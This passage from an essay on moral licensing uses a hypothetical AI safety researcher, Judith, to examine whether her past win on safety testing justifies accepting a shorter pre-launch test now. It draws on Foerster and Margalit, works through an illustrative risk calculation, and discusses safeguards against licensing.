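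To offset the new risk in Deigan's way, Judith would have to reduce the danger from the next model itself. She could, for example, accept two weeks of testing before launch if the company restricted access to the model until the other four weeks of testing were complete. Foerster makes a similar distinction in *Carbon offsetting*. Fixing a car's brakes prevents the driving from being harmful, rather than producing a benefit that outweighs the harm.

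Judith's record can still affect what we think of her. Foerster accepts that a person who does one bad thing and one very good thing may be no worse overall than someone who did neither. Colleagues who learn that she approved the short test can reasonably take into account the months she spent fighting for the long one. This may soften their judgement of her, but it doesn't make the short test safer.

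Foerster also recommends what he calls moral triaging, in which people who will run out of willpower before they meet all their obligations start with those that achieve the most for the effort. If Judith has the energy for only one more fight this year, she could reasonably let the short test go and press for better security instead. She would be choosing between future benefits, so she would not need to claim that last year's win had earned her anything.

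### Compromises to refuse whatever the gain

Margalit (2009) argues in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* that people must refuse some political compromises "come what may". He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. In his view, the framers of the US Constitution made such a compromise when they accepted slavery to form the Union. An earlier win can't justify a compromise of this kind if no future gain can.

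The two-week test is not a rotten compromise in this sense. Margalit says rotten compromises are a tiny subset of political compromises, and that shabby ones are bad but not always bad enough to refuse. Someone who believes an AI model could kill millions might also want an absolute limit on safety concessions, but would need a different argument for it. Margalit's argument is that inhuman regimes undermine morality by not treating humans as human, and an inadequate safety test does not do that. He also doesn't apply his limit equally to all inhuman regimes. A review in Commonweal points out that he regards some as worse than others, and compromise with Stalin's as more acceptable for that reason.

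Margalit's account of ordinary compromise is more useful to Judith. In the full sense of the word, both sides give something up, and in the proverbial case they meet halfway, which here would be four weeks, between two and six. If Judith accepted a two-week test and the head of product offered nothing in return, she would be giving in rather than compromising, and she would not have found out whether he would accept four.

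### The new-colleague test

Judith can check whether she is relying on a felt credit by asking whether a newly hired colleague in the same position, but with no record of wins, would accept the concession. This imaginary colleague has the same prospects, evidence about management and standing with the product team, and knows about any promise that comes with the job. She therefore has every legitimate reason that Judith's win could provide, and lacks only the feeling of having earned some leeway.

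An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Risk here means the chance, in percentage points, that the company releases a model with a dangerous capability nobody has found.

- Testing the next model for two weeks instead of six adds 3 points of risk.
- If Judith refuses, there is a 40% chance that the head of product offers four weeks, which adds only 1 point. Otherwise management overrules her and runs the two-week test anyway.
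- If she accepts, she keeps influence that will let her reduce the risk from later models by 0.5 points. If she refuses, she loses that influence, even if she gets the four-week test.
- Last year's win reduced the risk from earlier models by 2 points.

If she refuses, the expected added risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 points. Suppose Judith first makes the mistake of counting last year's win as a benefit of accepting:

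| | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Risk added to the next model | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Influence kept | −0.5 | 0 |
| Last year's win, wrongly counted | −2.0 | 0 |
| Total with the win | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Total without the win | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Last year's reduction in risk stays the same whatever Judith does now, so it should be counted for both options or for neither. Accepting seems far better when the reduction is counted only for accepting. Without it, accepting adds 2.5 points of risk and refusing adds 2.2, so Judith should refuse, as the new colleague would.

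On these assumptions, accepting is better only if

influence kept > chance of a better offer × risk the better offer would avoid

Here the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If the chance of a four-week offer were only 20%, the right side would fall to 0.4 and the new colleague would accept. Judith's win can legitimately affect the answer by changing these estimates. If she raises her estimate of that chance from 20% to 40% because management gave way last year, the win is a reason to refuse.

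Imagining a new colleague works less well against moral credentials. If Judith's record makes the short test look responsible to her, she will underestimate the risk it adds, and so will the colleague she imagines. A real colleague who estimates the risk independently would be a better check. Imagining a new colleague can also expose the opposite bias, where Judith can't bear to see her rule weakened and so turns down a deal the colleague would take.

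### Do any safeguards reduce licensing?

Soon after winning the rule, Judith could write down the conditions under which she would accept a shorter test. She would then find it harder to see breaking them as the kind of judgement call that moral credentials can excuse. But conditions can become outdated or distort judgement, as Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old commitments did.

She could also ask someone who had no part in the win to review the concession. If Rotella and colleagues are right that licensing happens mainly when people are observed, a reviewer who knows her record might make her feel more licensed. It would be better to choose someone who doesn't know her record, or at least to leave it out of the case she presents. A reviewer from the same company would still face the same commercial pressure.

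Finally, she could record wins and concessions separately and justify each concession without mentioning the wins. This would stop her from subtracting one from the other. But a list of achievements might encourage the concrete thinking that Mullen and Monin link to licensing in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*.

No test of these three safeguards has turned up, although that means little without a thorough search. Gwiazda noted in 2023 that little work had been done on reducing licensing, and tested whether making people feel grateful would help. The study found no licensing effect, so it couldn't answer the question.

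Other researchers have tried to change how people think about their good deeds. *Can previous proenvironmental behaviours influence subsequent environmental behaviours* reports three studies in which earlier environmentally friendly behaviour led to less of it later. Focusing people on their commitment to the goal, rather than their progress towards it, reduced the effect. The evidence that abstract thinking prevents licensing is weaker. Martuza and Kim's 2024 registered replication of Conway and Peetz found moral consistency, but no licensing for abstract thinking to prevent.

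In a blog post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Neil Levy suggests making offsets automatic, so that people never allow themselves more than they have made up for. For Judith, this could mean a rule that every shortened test triggers extra monitoring after release. Levy gives no evidence that automatic offsets work.

The case for Judith's three safeguards therefore depends mainly on their other benefits. An independent reviewer may notice mistakes caused by loyalty, money or wishful thinking, and written reasons help colleagues challenge a decision later. Those benefits would remain even if moral licensing did not exist.

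### When suspicion does harm

An insider who worries too much about licensing may refuse compromises she ought to accept. If the chance of a four-week offer is 20%, refusing adds an expected 2.6 points of risk and accepting adds 2.5. If Judith refuses only to prove that she isn't resting on her record, she slightly increases the expected risk. She may already lean towards refusing, because people tend to see their own concessions as real sacrifices and play down the other side's. Margalit thinks this is partly why doves struggle to win support for compromises, since hawks can always accuse them of capitulating.

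Suspicion can also be unfair to colleagues. If someone tells Judith that she agreed only because she thinks she has earned it, she can't prove otherwise. The accusation is easiest to make against the people who have achieved most. It would also usually be wrong, since even the largest licensing effect in the earlier illustration with 100 insiders explained only about a third of acceptances.

Colleagues who doubt the concession can challenge it without guessing at Judith's motives. They can ask her to defend the two-week test using only reasons a new colleague could give. If she can, her record doesn't matter, and if she can't, they have grounds to oppose the concession.
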